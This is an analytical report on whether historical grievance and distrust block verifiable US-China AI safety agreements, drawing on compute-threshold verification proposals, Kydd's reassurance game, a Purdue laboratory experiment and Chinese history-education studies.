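# Historical grievance and distrust as obstacles to verifiable AI safety agreements

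## What grievance, distrust and verification mean, and why AI agreements need all three considered

An AI safety agreement is a deal between governments to limit or oversee some kinds of artificial intelligence because they could do great harm, including to the countries that build them. Rival powers have signed arms control treaties with inspectors and data exchanges, but nothing comparable for AI. A deal between the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, would matter most, and commentators mostly attribute its absence to distrust. Some of that distrust concerns AI itself. Some may come from memories of past injuries inflicted by the other country, but it is much less clear whether those memories have an effect of their own.

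Suppose one government has the world's most advanced AI developers and another's developers trail by six months. Both fear that AI systems able to design their own successors could escape human control. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) roughly estimates that, in a similar situation, the follower would catch up in 12 months if the leader halted alone. Catching up takes longer than six months because the follower learns partly from the leader and has less to learn as the gap closes. If both halt, neither loses its position and both face less risk of catastrophe, but each would still gain by continuing in secret.

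The two may also have a history of grievances. The follower's officials might remember that the leader cut off their supply of advanced chips, while the leader's officials might believe that the follower's companies copied the leader's models and that the follower's government ignored it. When one side then proposes a pause, the other has grounds to suspect a trick.

*Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the FBI and the National Security Agency accused Chinese laboratories of systematically extracting data from American competitors, probably with their government's knowledge, while China worried that talk of AI safety was a pretext for preserving America's lead. In an essay that month, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American developer Anthropic, called for a slowdown in AI development and recommended that Washington keep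 restricting China's chip purchases. China's state-run Global Times called it a "Cold War playbook", according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). Chinese suspicion had a good present-day basis here, because the same document proposed both restraint and containment.

### What an AI agreement would restrict

A modern AI model consists mostly of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which largely determine how it responds to an input. As the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains, training adjusts the weights repeatedly while the model learns from data. Training compute is the amount of calculation this takes. Developers train models on AI chips, specialised processors often called GPUs, which they install by the thousand in data centres.

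Most proposals target training because it is the most visible step. Barnett (2026) estimates in *The Closing Window* that training a frontier model takes 10,000 or even 100,000 chips, while a single cluster of a few chips can run it afterwards. The weights of the top open models take up around a terabyte and fit on a portable drive. Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a regime in which governments ban training runs above a compute threshold, gather AI chips into monitored data centres, track newly made chips, and restrict research that would defeat the threshold. People could keep using existing models under this regime.

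The threshold would become less useful unless the parties kept updating it. Estimates of how much better methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability range from a factor of 3 to a factor of 60 a year. For a training run of the same length, a model that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 11,000 in two years at the low estimate and fewer than 30 at the high one. The parties would therefore have to lower the threshold regularly, and each change would give both of them a chance to leave the agreement.

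An agreement could cover something less ambitious than limits on training. It could set conditions on release. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, give the example of requiring developers to test how far a new model would ease access to weapons of mass destruction, and to deal with any unmanageable risk before wide deployment. An agreement could also keep humans in charge of weapons. In November 2024, the American and Chinese heads of state agreed to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, as Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) note in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*. Or it could require notice of accidents, which the two governments were exploring, according to Lim and Kok (2026) in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. Wagman (2026),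 in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes that the parties agree in advance on warning signs, such as AI doing a fast-growing share of AI research, and slow specified kinds of development when the signs appear.

Some breaches of these promises would be easier to see from abroad than others. Big data centres are hard to hide. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) relies on one open-research analysis showing that outsiders can detect a site with the computing power of 10,000 H100s (a widely used Nvidia chip), though that analysis does not establish how small a site could escape notice. Finding a data centre also does not reveal which calculations it runs. Baker and colleagues therefore divide verification into two tasks. The first is checking a state's declared uses, which requires access to hardware that holds commercial and military secrets. The second is ruling out undeclared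 uses, which requires proving that there are none.

Model weights are harder to verify, because a state that deletes a dangerous model cannot show that it kept no copy. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. Software inside weapons is also very hard to verify. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), think states could verify rules on data-centre AI within a few years if they made a serious effort, but see severe political obstacles to detailed rules on AI in mobile devices such as weapons. A duty to report accidents is nearly impossible to check, since a state that reports none may have had none.

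### What verification can and cannot do about distrust

*Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the United Nations disarmament institute UNIDIR and the London research centre VERTIC, defines verification as gathering and analysing information to judge whether parties are complying with an agreement. The purposes of verification include detecting violations early enough for other parties to respond, deterring violations, and letting compliant parties show that they are complying. The handbook also describes a rule of reciprocity, under which a party that wants intrusive verification of others must normally accept equally intrusive verification of itself.

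That rule is a serious problem for AI. Monitoring good enough to show compliance may also reveal secrets that weaken the state under inspection. Political scientists Coe and Vaynman, whom Gan cites, think this transparency-security trade-off explains why arms control is rare. A government that expects the worst of its rival will see more danger in every secret it exposes.

Distrust also affects how a government interprets inspection results. Suppose, with invented numbers, that inspectors find an unexplained gap in a data centre's power records, and that such gaps are three times as common among cheats as among honest parties. By Bayes' rule, a government that had put the chance of cheating at 20 percent should raise it to about 43 percent, while one that started at 60 percent should raise it to about 82 percent. Both governments have reasoned correctly from the same record, but the second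 is much more likely to treat the gap as a breach. That could end the agreement even if no violation took place.

Wagman thinks a pact can do without trust if cheating is detectable and its consequences are severe enough to make compliance the rational choice. Barnett thinks rivals need some minimum of trust even to accept mutual inspection. Xiao (2026), writing from Tsinghua University in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, likewise thinks official talks need a minimum of mutual confidence, and considers the obstacles more political than technical. But Barnett's own example supports Wagman's case. Under the START treaties, the United States and the Soviet Union accepted invasive monitoring of nuclear sites despite deep mutual distrust, so the minimum cannot be very high. It is probably not zero, because each side still has to sign, admit inspectors and believe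 at least part of what they report.

States that can't reach a verifiable agreement can start with confidence-building measures, which are modest steps, such as a hotline or advance notice, that lower the risk of misreading without limiting what either side can build. The Open Skies Treaty, one of Bucknall and colleagues' examples, let members fly unarmed aircraft with standard sensors over one another's territory. For AI, Xiao proposes designated emergency contact points in the relevant agencies, and UNIDIR's *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) offers a longer list of candidates. For the current American-Chinese dialogue, Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends regular ties between government technical experts and considers even an agreed set of red lines too much to hope for in the next phase.

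### Grievance, distrust and real conflicts of interest

A historical grievance is a belief, shared within a country, that another country wronged it in the past and has not made amends. Many South Koreans hold one against Japan over its colonial rule from 1910 to 1945. Contested historical memory is a broader term that covers disagreement, between countries or within one, about what happened, who was to blame and whether the matter is settled. Japan and South Korea also have such disagreements, and Deacon (2024), in *Mnemonic Encounters*, asks why these "history wars" endure and override incentives to reconcile.

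Memory in this sense differs from history. The introduction to *Collective Memory in International Relations* describes it as the "active past", which is not necessarily knowledge about the past. A grievance can therefore be sincere and politically powerful whether or not the facts support it. *The Politics of Memory*, a review of the research, distinguishes memory conflicts within states from those between them, but grants that the boundary often blurs. Domestic conflicts matter for treaties because a government may settle an old dispute with its neighbour and still face voters or an opposition party who consider it unsettled.

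The political scientist Andrew Kydd uses "trust" to mean a belief about what the other side wants. E-International Relations' *Does Cooperation at the International Level Require Trust?* quotes his definition: to trust is to believe the other side is "willing to reciprocate cooperation", and to mistrust is to believe it prefers to exploit yours. This belief can be expressed as the probability one government assigns to the other preferring mutual cooperation to exploiting it. Distrust is a low probability, whether or not it is justified. This meaning is narrower than the everyday one. A government might set the probability at 0.1 and still expect its rival to obey a treaty because inspectors would catch any cheating.

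Grievance and distrust can each exist without the other. A South Korean official might think Japan's apologies inadequate and still find Tokyo entirely predictable as a trading partner. A government can also distrust a country that has never harmed it, because that country is powerful and secretive.

A conflict of interest differs from both grievance and distrust. If both governments could read each other's minds, unjustified distrust would vanish. A grievance might well survive, since knowing a country's present intentions does not repair an old injury. A conflict of interest would remain unchanged. If one government would rather win the AI race than have both sides slow down, its rival is right to distrust it.

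The AI dispute mixes distrust with bargaining over real stakes. China's worry that safety is a pretext is distrust. Its frequent request that Washington ease chip controls before talks looks more like bargaining, and so, probably, does President Trump's reason for rejecting a slowdown, "whoever wins AI wins". Historical grievance is harder to find. The causes of mistrust that Xiao lists are all recent, and include the quarrel over copied models, American restrictions on Chinese robots, and a Chinese vulnerability database's report of a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude. A chip embargo could become a grievance in time. But present causes may already be enough to explain the deadlock, so anyone who claims that historical grievance blocks an AI agreement has to show that it adds something to them.

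The remedies differ too. Against distrust, a state can try reassurance, which means acting to convince the other that their intentions are compatible. Hostile states can also make promises, so reassurance usually needs a costly signal, an action that a state with hostile aims would be less willing to take than one without them. *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd, 2000) showed that such signals can work if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. The signals don't resolve a conflict of interest, where the agreement has to offer each side more or make cheating less rewarding. They may not do much about a grievance either, since a state can believe in its neighbour's present goodwill and still want an apology.

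### How the past could obstruct an agreement

Grievance affects agreements most directly by changing what a country believes about the other side. A country that remembers a betrayal may start with less trust, demand more inspection and discount gestures meant to reassure it. Researchers can use game-theoretic models to work out what follows from low trust, and experiments to test whether reminding people of past wrongs lowers trust.

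A leader who holds no such beliefs still needs approval at home. Domestic legitimacy means that the public, legislature and officials of a country that joins an agreement accept it as proper. A grievance gives opponents an argument against the agreement, because they can point to what the rival did before without having to prove that it is cheating now. Rivalry alone has some of this effect. Baker and colleagues cite reporting that technology lobbyists turned back a push for AI regulation in the US Congress by arguing that strict rules would give America's edge to China. Surveys that ask whether people would accept a deal with an old enemy are the most relevant evidence on approval, though they measure opinion before any real campaign against a treaty has begun.

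An agreement also has to be durable, meaning that it stays in force and is obeyed over time, including after a crisis or a change of government. A grievance that one leader sets aside can be taken up by the next. AI makes durability harder to achieve. In Gan's worked example, a mutual pause remains worthwhile to both sides for 18.9 months, because growing stocks of chips shorten the time in which a country could answer a secret advance. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that to 31.8 months, and doubling it rules out the pause from the start. Gan's two countries have no history with each other, and the figures are illustrative. But if a grievance makes a state insist on more checking for the same reassurance, it raises the cost of monitoring, which in the example must stay below double for a pause to be worthwhile. Comparative studies of arms control and case histories of particular treaties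 are the best evidence on durability, since only they follow real agreements over years.

None of this evidence comes from AI agreements. No published study seems to test whether a historical grievance affects one, and rivals have not yet made any with inspections that researchers could study. The technical literature also covers little of the politics. *How to Catch a GPU* leaves out how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, and warns that sovereignty may become an obstacle before technology does. This report therefore has to rely on evidence from arms control and other security agreements, which probably applies to AI unevenly. Findings about how countries see each other should carry over best, because those beliefs depend more on the country than on the weapon. Findings about public approval are less certain to apply, because voters have had decades to form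 a view of missiles and much less time to form one of training runs. Findings about durability carry over worst. The first START treaty ran for fifteen years on fixed limits for missiles and warheads, whereas on the estimates Barnett cites, a compute threshold could be badly out of date within a year.

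## Game models of distrust, and a laboratory test of them

Two governments can both want an AI agreement and still fail to reach one because neither can be sure the other means to keep it. This is an example of what political scientists call the security dilemma, in which states that wish each other no harm end up competing because each prepares for the chance that the other is hostile. Scholars disagree about how bad the problem is. Offensive realists think a state can almost never be confident about another's intentions and has to plan for the worst. If they are right, historical grievance hardly matters, since states with spotless records would distrust each other anyway. Their critics think states with good intentions can usually demonstrate them. On that view, a grievance matters to the extent that it makes this harder, and game theory gives a way to work out how much.

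### The reassurance game

The critics' best-known argument rests on a game that Kydd published in 2000 and developed in a 2005 book. Each of the two players is either benign or hostile. A benign player would rather cooperate with a cooperative partner than exploit it, and a hostile player would rather exploit it. Each player knows its own type but not the other's. Prior trust, written t, is the probability each player initially assigns to the other being benign.

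In each round, both players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. For an AI agreement, cooperating might mean keeping to a limit on training runs, and defecting might mean breaking it in secret. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, print the following payoffs, in which a higher number is better:

| Outcome | Benign player gets | Hostile player gets |
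|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 1 |
| Player defects, other cooperates | 1 | 2 |
| Both defect | 0 | 0 |
| Player cooperates, other defects | −1 | −1 |

In a one-round game, a hostile player defects, because that gets it 2 instead of 1 against a cooperator and 0 instead of −1 against a defector. Let t be the probability a benign player assigns to the other player being benign. If it cooperates, it gets 2 when the other is benign and also cooperates, and −1 when the other is hostile, for an expected payoff of 3t − 1. If it defects, it gets 1 from a benign player who cooperates and 0 from a hostile one, for an expected payoff of t. Cooperating is therefore better only when t is above one half. Two benign players who each put t at 40 percent will both defect and get 0, though they would have received 2 each by cooperating.

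Kydd's remedy is to add an earlier round whose payoffs are the main round's multiplied by a factor α, so at α = 0.5 the first round matters half as much as the main one. After the first round, each player sees what the other did, revises its trust and plays the main round. One of his illustrations is a trade treaty followed by a security treaty.

The first round is most useful if benign players cooperate and hostile players don't, since each player's move then reveals its type. Game theorists call this a separating equilibrium. It holds only if hostile players don't want to fake cooperation and benign players aren't too frightened to cooperate.

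Faking lowers a hostile player's immediate payoff by α, whatever the other player does. The hostile player gets α instead of 2α against a cooperator, and −α instead of 0 against a defector. In return, it has a probability t of facing a benign player it has fooled, whom it can exploit for 2 in the main round. So a hostile player gains nothing by faking if α ≥ 2t.

For a benign player, cooperating in the first round gains α if the other player is benign (2α instead of α) and loses α if the other is hostile (−α instead of 0). If the probability t that the other player is benign is below one half, this is an expected loss of (1 − 2t)α. In return, the player has probability t of getting 2 from mutual cooperation in the main round. Defecting in the first round would forfeit that chance, because the other player would take the defector for hostile. So cooperating is at least as good as defecting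 if (1 − 2t)α ≤ 2t, or α ≤ 2t/(1 − 2t).

Both types therefore stand to gain 2t from making a good impression, but the hostile player loses α by doing so and the benign player loses only (1 − 2t)α. As long as t is above zero, the benign player loses less, so some level of stakes will always be acceptable to a benign player and not to a hostile one. Kydd therefore wrote that benign states can cooperate "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with".

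### How small the first step has to be

The two bounds tell us how much room there is for error at each level of trust.

| Prior trust t | Lowest workable α | Highest workable α | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.80 | 4.00 | 5.0 |
| 0.33 | 0.67 | 2.00 | 3.0 |
| 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 1.7 |
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 1.1 |

At t = 1/3, the first step can be anywhere from two-thirds as important as the main agreement to twice as important. At t = 0.1, it has to be between a fifth and a quarter as important. If it is only 0.15 times as important, some hostile states will cooperate too, so cooperation is weaker evidence of benign intent. If it is 0.3 times as important, even benign states will refuse. A usable first step always exists in theory, but very distrustful states have to choose its size much more precisely. If the two rounds must have equal stakes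 (α = 1), separation is possible only when t is at least one quarter.

This is a serious difficulty for AI because α is a ratio, and to set it both governments must roughly agree on what the main agreement is worth. The value of a limit on training compute depends on how quickly better methods erode it, and published estimates of that rate differ widely. Governments that can't agree on the rate are unlikely to agree on the value of a first step to within 25 percent. Each player in the game also sees the other's first move perfectly, but some moves on AI, such as deleting a dangerous model, can't be checked from abroad and so can't serve as signals.

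The figures in the table also assume that the two sides trust each other equally, which may not hold if only one side has a grievance. Suppose one state puts t at 1/3 and the other, remembering an injury, puts it at 0.1. If the first state is hostile, it will fake cooperation at any stakes below 0.67. If the second is benign, it will refuse any stakes above 0.25. No single α avoids both problems, so separation needs unequal stakes, with the aggrieved state taking the smaller step. Yoder and Haynes report that unequal trust left Kydd's substantive results unchanged, but it does make the terms harder to set, especially between governments that insist on equal obligations.

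Outside the workable range, when trust is low and the stakes are too high, everyone defects in both rounds, as offensive realists would expect. When trust is low and the stakes are too low, hostile players sometimes cooperate in the first round, and benign players cooperate only sometimes in the main round. When trust is above one half and the first-round stakes are low, everyone cooperates in the first round, and hostile players then defect.

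Kydd, like Yoder and Haynes, sets aside the outcome in which every player defects because they all expect each other to. Defecting is the best reply to that expectation at any level of trust. They think it unrealistic that players who trust each other enough would settle on this outcome when they could both do better. That seems reasonable for strangers in a laboratory, but less obviously so for two governments that have spent decades expecting the worst of each other, since even a benign government may think the other no longer expects it to cooperate.

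### The Purdue experiment

Yoder and Haynes tested whether people behave as the game predicts. They recruited 321 subjects, almost all undergraduates, at an economics laboratory at Purdue University, and collected 8,046 observations over 18 sessions. In each session, subjects played the two-round game between 24 and 43 times, paired at random each time. They learned their own type and the probability that their partner was benign, which was 1/3, 1/2 or 2/3. The first-round stakes, α, were 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1 or 2.

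In the main round, benign subjects earned $1 for mutual cooperation, $0.67 for defecting against a cooperator, $0.33 for mutual defection and nothing for cooperating with a defector. Hostile subjects earned $0.67 for mutual cooperation and $1 for defecting against a cooperator. Each amount is the payoff in the first table plus one, divided by three. Between the rounds, subjects saw what their partner had done and guessed the partner's type, earning $0.50 if they were right. They also rated their confidence in the guess from 50 to 100 percent.

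The experimenters chose conditions that favoured cooperation. After a pilot using only the lowest level of trust produced much less cooperation than the theory implied, they added higher levels. If everyone had played as the theory prescribes, benign subjects would have cooperated in the first round under 17 of the 18 combinations of trust and stakes, and benign pairs would always have cooperated in the main round under 14 of them.

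The mechanism worked in the direction Kydd predicted. As the stakes rose, hostile subjects stopped cooperating sooner than benign ones did. Benign subjects made fewer than 60 percent of the cooperative moves at α = 0.2 and nearly 85 percent at α = 2. Cooperation was therefore a stronger sign of benign intent at higher stakes, and subjects raised their trust more after seeing it. But few benign subjects were willing to take the risk at α = 2, so benign pairs cooperated most in the main round when the first-round stakes were intermediate.

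The effect was disappointingly small. Across all levels of trust, cooperation between benign pairs in the main round peaked at just over 40 percent, at α = 0.6. With prior trust of 2/3, it peaked at 54 percent, at α = 1. With prior trust of 1/3, benign pairs failed to cooperate 60 to 80 percent of the time even at stakes between 0.4 and 1. In theory, every benign pair should have cooperated at two of the stakes tested there, 0.8 and 1, because both lie inside the workable range for t = 1/3.

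Yoder and Haynes acknowledge that some of this shortfall is compatible with the game, because the workable range shrinks as trust falls, so people who misjudge it slightly will fail more often. But they also found mistakes that looked like excessive pessimism. Benign subjects defected 43.4 percent of the time under conditions where cooperating in the first round was the better choice, even given how the other subjects actually played. For example, with high trust and α = 0.6, first-round cooperation earned an average of $0.91 and defection $0.65. Risk aversion could explain part of that, but it can't easily explain why the subjects who defected also learned less. After watching their partner cooperate, they raised their trust by 0.189 on average, compared with 0.254 for subjects who had cooperated, and they guessed their partner's type correctly 65 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent.

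Yoder and Haynes conclude that offensive realism fails as a theory of what rational states must do, but may describe how some people behave. That seems right, and it matters for agreements because a minority of pessimists makes cooperation riskier for everyone else.

The participants were students playing for small sums, so it is uncertain how far the results apply to governments. Yoder and Haynes argue that policymakers are probably more practised at this kind of reasoning, so if students' behaviour moves in the direction the theory predicts, officials' behaviour should too. By the same argument, officials might come closer to the predicted rates of cooperation, in which case the experiment overstates the difficulty of cooperating. A 2022 meta-analysis by the Harvard political scientist Kertzer gives some reason to doubt that the gap between students and officials is large. It covered 162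 paired treatments, in which researchers ran the same experiment on political elites and on the public, and found that political scientists overstate the differences in how the two groups make decisions. The small stakes are less of a concern than they might be, because the game depends on ratios of payoffs, but no participant faced a loss that could end a career or a state.

A bigger limitation here is that the players had no history. They met a new partner each time and knew nothing about that partner's type except a correct probability supplied by the experimenters. Governments have to form t for themselves, from a record that each side may remember differently. The experiment therefore provides good evidence about the effects of low trust but none about its causes. It does show that grievance isn't necessary for failure, since strangers failed most of the time when told that their partner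 was probably hostile. History could make things worse by distorting how people judge each other, but it could also help, because a long relationship provides much more information than a single move.

### Why reassurance may be harder than the game implies

Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, argues that models like Kydd's rest on assumptions that make reassurance look easier than it is. He compares reassurance with coercive bargaining, in which a state wants its rival to believe it will fight over something. Most scholars accept that states can signal this willingness to fight reasonably well. Yoder thinks reassurance faces three barriers that coercive bargaining mostly doesn't.

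Shifts in power are one of them. A rising state has good reason to cooperate while it is weak, whatever its intentions, because open hostility would provoke stronger states into stopping its rise, so its good behaviour is weak evidence about what it will do later. Yoder uses this to explain why American observers found it so hard to judge China's intentions in the early 2000s. China had shown little sign of wanting to overturn the international order, but it would have behaved in much the same way if it had wanted to. In AI, a follower that expects to catch up is in the position of a rising state. It could sign an agreement sincerely, or to stop the leader pulling further ahead, and then leave once the gap had closed. A leader that gives up part of its advantage signals its intentions much more clearly, but it also takes a much larger risk.

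Another barrier is that the available signals of reassurance often hurt honest states too. A leader who publicly threatens to fight is punished politically only for backing down, so the threat does no harm to a leader who means it. Few reassuring signals work this way. A state that cuts its forces or forgoes an easy expansion also becomes more vulnerable to third parties, and one that accepts lopsided economic dependence gives its partner leverage over it. Public promises don't help much either. Yoder cites experiments in which voters punished leaders less for breaking assurances than for failing to carry out threats, or didn't punish them at all, and he notes that hawkish publics are common. A public with a grievance is presumably the least likely to punish a leader for breaking a promise to the country it resents.

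A small extension of the game shows why this matters most where trust is low. Suppose cooperating in the first round lowers either type's payoff by a fixed amount, for example by exposing it to a third country. At t = 0.1, the expected gain from being believed is 2t, or 0.2, so a loss of 0.2 is enough to stop a benign state from signalling at all, however small the first-round stakes. At t = 1/3, the loss would have to reach 0.67. An American government that feared losing ground to several rivals at once, not only China, would face a loss of this kind from any restraint on AI.

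Kydd's players are benign or hostile in general, but real states agree on some issues and clash on others, and outsiders often can't tell which issue explains an action. Yoder's main example is China's push for control in the South China Sea. The motive could be natural resources, regional military power, control of trade routes or national identity, and the United States has much more reason to worry about some of these than others. A state with broad ambitions will naturally claim a narrow motive, as Nazi Germany did in the 1930s when it presented its expansion as the reunification of ethnic Germans.

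Historical grievance makes this ambiguity worse. A state may truthfully say that it only wants to right an old wrong, but its rival can't verify this, and a state that wants much more can say the same thing. The problem is likely to arise with AI, where a state might refuse inspectors because its people remember foreign intrusion, because it wants to protect commercial secrets, or because it is hiding a training run.

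Optimists have reasonable answers to some of these problems. Yoder does not think reassurance is impossible, and formal models identify conditions under which transparency, alliances and international institutions make it easier. A declining state can contain a rising one to a limited degree regardless of how the rising state behaves, which leaves a hostile state with less to gain by pretending to be benign. It can also withdraw from a region and see what the rising state does there. Imperfect signals can also build trust. Suppose trust starts at t = 0.1, and benign states make a certain gesture 80 percent of the time while hostile ones make it 20 percent of the time. By Bayes' rule, one such gesture raises trust to about 0.31 and a second, independent one raises it to 0.64, which is enough for cooperation in the main round. But the gestures may not be independent, because a hostile state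 that knows it needs two has a reason to fake both.

Kydd's main historical example is Mikhail Gorbachev, who reassured the West at the end of the Cold War after forty years of mutual distrust. But the Soviet Union was declining, so Western governments had less reason to suspect that it was cooperating only until it grew stronger. They would have more reason to suspect that of a China that is catching up in AI.

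Wagman's alternative, a pact under which cheating does a state more harm than good, would let states cooperate without trust. But a hostile state's compliance would then reveal little about its aims. *Trust, cooperation, and the tradeoffs of reciprocity* (2024) models this problem formally. A state that strictly repays cooperation with cooperation, and defection with defection, gives hostile states a strong incentive to behave well, which makes good behaviour less informative. A looser policy produces more credible signals but gives up some short-term cooperation with hostile states. An AI agreement with strict inspections and penalties could therefore last for years without increasing trust, which would be a problem if monitoring later failed or the parties had to renegotiate the limits. The parties would also need some reassurance before they let inspectors in, because of the transparency-security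 trade-off.

### Where a grievance would enter the game

Kydd's game doesn't include grievance, but grievance could affect it in three places, the simplest of which is prior trust, t. Suppose an injury lowers t from 1/3 to 0.1 on both sides. A first step with α = 1 used to identify benign states, but now even they refuse it. Steps with α between 0.20 and 0.25 would now work, though before the injury they were too small to identify benign states. So after a betrayal, a state can't simply repeat a gesture that once reassured its rival. The lower prior may be justified, because t should fall if the injury was good evidence about the other state's aims.

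A grievance could also change how a government reads new signals. A benign player cooperates in the main round only if its trust reaches one half. Suppose a recipient's trust starts at 1/3, and it thinks benign states always make a certain gesture. If it thinks hostile states fake the gesture 20 percent of the time, seeing it raises its trust to 0.71. If it thinks they fake it 60 percent of the time, its trust rises only to 0.45, and it defects. This hurts both sides, because a benign sender who expects disbelief has no reason to take the risk.

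There is evidence that people read signals this way, although it doesn't isolate historical grievance. In *The Price of Peace*, Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2019) ran two survey experiments with members of the American public about the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Costly signals most changed the beliefs of people who needed reassurance least, so the signals polarised opinion. Committees may not correct the problem. In a large experiment published in 2025, Kertzer and three colleagues found that groups began with a higher estimate of an adversary's resolve than individuals did, and changed it less when they got new information. That experiment concerned willingness to fight, so it bears on reassurance only by analogy. Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek (2024) surveyed the American and Chinese publics and found in both the kind of thinking that drives a security dilemma, more strongly among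 Chinese respondents. Asking people to take the other country's perspective often made them favour escalation.

Finally, a grievance may change what the outcomes are worth. A country that remembers a betrayal may find a second one much worse than the first. If both states value cooperating with a defector at −3 instead of −1, the same reasoning gives a workable range at t = 1/3 of 0.29 to 0.40 instead of 0.67 to 2, so the states behave as if trust had changed even though it hasn't.

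A grievance could also make mutual cooperation less attractive, because cooperating means dealing normally with a country that never made amends. If the value of mutual cooperation to a benign state fell from 2 to below 1, that state would prefer to exploit its partner and would by definition have become hostile. A costly signal from its partner would not help, because the state would defect even if it were certain of its partner's good intentions.

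*Endogenous preferences, credible signaling, and the security dilemma* presents a formal model in which one state's conduct can change another's preferences. In the model, a benign state has a reason to start cooperating, and even to keep cooperating with an unfriendly partner, in the hope of changing what the partner wants. It seems just as plausible that a country which felt deliberately held back, for instance by a chip embargo, could come to prefer winning the AI race to mutual restraint.

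## Experiments and surveys on whether historical memory creates distrust

In the reassurance game, a grievance could lower a state's trust, lead it to discount friendly gestures or change what it wants. Researchers have tested whether memories of national injury have these effects, mostly on students and ordinary citizens, and their results seem to conflict. In experiments, people who have just read about an old injury to their country become slightly more suspicious of foreign governments. But in surveys that ask people which countries they trust, differences in historical memory explain very little of the variation in answers.

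### A grievance taught in schools

China's "century of humiliation" is the best-studied case. The phrase refers to the period from the start of the First Opium War in 1839 to the Communist victory in 1949, when foreign powers repeatedly defeated China and took territory and privileges from it. *National Humiliation, History Education, and the Politics of Historical Memory* (Wang 2008) describes how the Communist Party made this period central to history teaching. Days after the army crushed the Tiananmen protests in June 1989, the Chinese leader Deng Xiaoping told military commanders that the Party's biggest mistake of the previous ten years had been in education, and that it had not told people enough about "what China was like in the old days". In 1991 the Party began a Patriotic Education Campaign aimed mainly at the young. The new textbooks blamed the West for China's suffering, whereas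 the Mao-era account of modern history had celebrated how China won independence.

Chinese writers used this theme before 1949, but the Party has chosen when to stress it. From the 1950s to the 1970s, Beijing avoided disputes with Japan over the Second World War because it had more pressing strategic interests. It began attacking Japan's version of the war in the early 1980s, for domestic political reasons. Chang finds in *Recalling Victory, Recounting Greatness* that under Xi Jinping the official memory of the war has shifted from victimhood towards victory.

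An old injury doesn't automatically become a political force. According to *National Humiliation and International Conflict* (Masterson 2020), Hindu nationalists in India drew on themes of humiliation that predated independence in 1947, but had little political success until the late 1980s. Masterson thinks such stories spread when the government doesn't suppress them, their promoters have schools, media or party networks to carry them, and the audience has enough to live on. If he is right, the severity of an injury is a weaker guide to its present influence than who is teaching it, and to whom.

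The Chinese grievance is also less focused on the United States than an American negotiator might assume. Britain fought the Opium War, and Japan did the most damage in the twentieth century. The United States contributed troops to the eight-country force that defeated the Boxer Rebellion, an anti-foreign uprising of 1899 to 1901, but it was one of many intruders. So the grievance probably encourages suspicion of foreign powers in general more than of the United States in particular.

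### What a textbook passage does to its readers

Xu and Zhao (2023), in *The Power of History*, tested this idea on 1,890 urban Chinese recruited online, randomly giving each participant one of four texts. One group (470 people) read excerpts from secondary-school textbooks that present the Boxer Rebellion as heroic and leave out its violence. A second (493) read a more balanced account by Chinese historians. A third (460) read a news report about the Chinese women's volleyball team winning gold at the 2016 Olympics, which was meant to stir patriotic feeling without any history. The comparison group (467) read an article on interior design.

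Participants then answered questions, some of which formed an index of "victim sentiment" covering national shame, suspicion of foreigners and a sense of national superiority. Wu, a Stanford researcher who reran the analysis under Xu's supervision, found that readers of the textbook passage scored 0.13 standard deviations higher on the index than readers of the design article. If scores follow a bell curve, the average reader of the passage would score at the 55th percentile of the comparison group. With about 470 people in each group, the margin of error is nearly as large as the effect, so the true effect could be close to zero or about twice as large.

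People who read the passage also became more likely to see foreign governments' actions in disputes as attempts to slow China's rise, and less likely to see them as legitimate ways to protect national interests. They preferred tougher policies, particularly in the trade dispute with the United States and over American sanctions on Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company. The Huawei result is the most relevant here because those sanctions restricted access to technology, much as chip controls do now.

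The volleyball report moved suspicion and hawkishness in the same direction as the textbook passage, though its effects were smaller and only marginally significant. Since the report didn't mention invasion, some of the passage's effect probably came from making people think of themselves as Chinese, not from reminding them of an injury. The balanced history had no clear effect on victim sentiment, so how the events are told seems to matter more than the events themselves.

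The passage raised victim sentiment by 0.2 standard deviations among people without a college degree, but had no significant effect on graduates' victim sentiment or foreign policy preferences. Wu suggests that graduates have access to more sources and read more critically. But they may have absorbed the story so thoroughly that one more passage added nothing. *How Do Narratives of Historical Victimization in China Shape National Identity*, a brief on the study from SCCEI, a Stanford research centre, reports that Xu and Zhao think lifelong exposure makes their experiment understate the story's influence. Nearly all officials are graduates, so Wu's explanation would imply that the story has little influence on them, while the other would imply that it has already shaped their views.

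Other research gives some support to the idea that graduates have already absorbed the story. Davide Cantoni and colleagues (2017) studied a reform that introduced new politics textbooks to different Chinese provinces in different years. Peking University students who had studied the new books had views closer to those the government wanted, including more trust in officials and more scepticism about free markets. So textbooks can change the beliefs of even the best-educated Chinese for years, although the study did not focus on distrust of foreign countries.

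By a rough calculation, reading a single passage would have little effect in Kydd's game. Suppose that a third of a population thinks a rival state is benign, and that the passage lowers trust by 0.13 standard deviations, as much as it raised victim sentiment. The share would fall to about 29 percent. If prior trust fell by the same amount, the workable stakes for a first cooperative step would move from between 0.67 and 2 to between about 0.57 and 1.35, so many of the steps that worked before would still work. Lowering trust to 10 percent, as in the earlier example of a betrayal, would take a shift of about 0.85 standard deviations, more than six times as large. Years of lessons and television might add up to that, but an experiment with one short text can't test whether they do.

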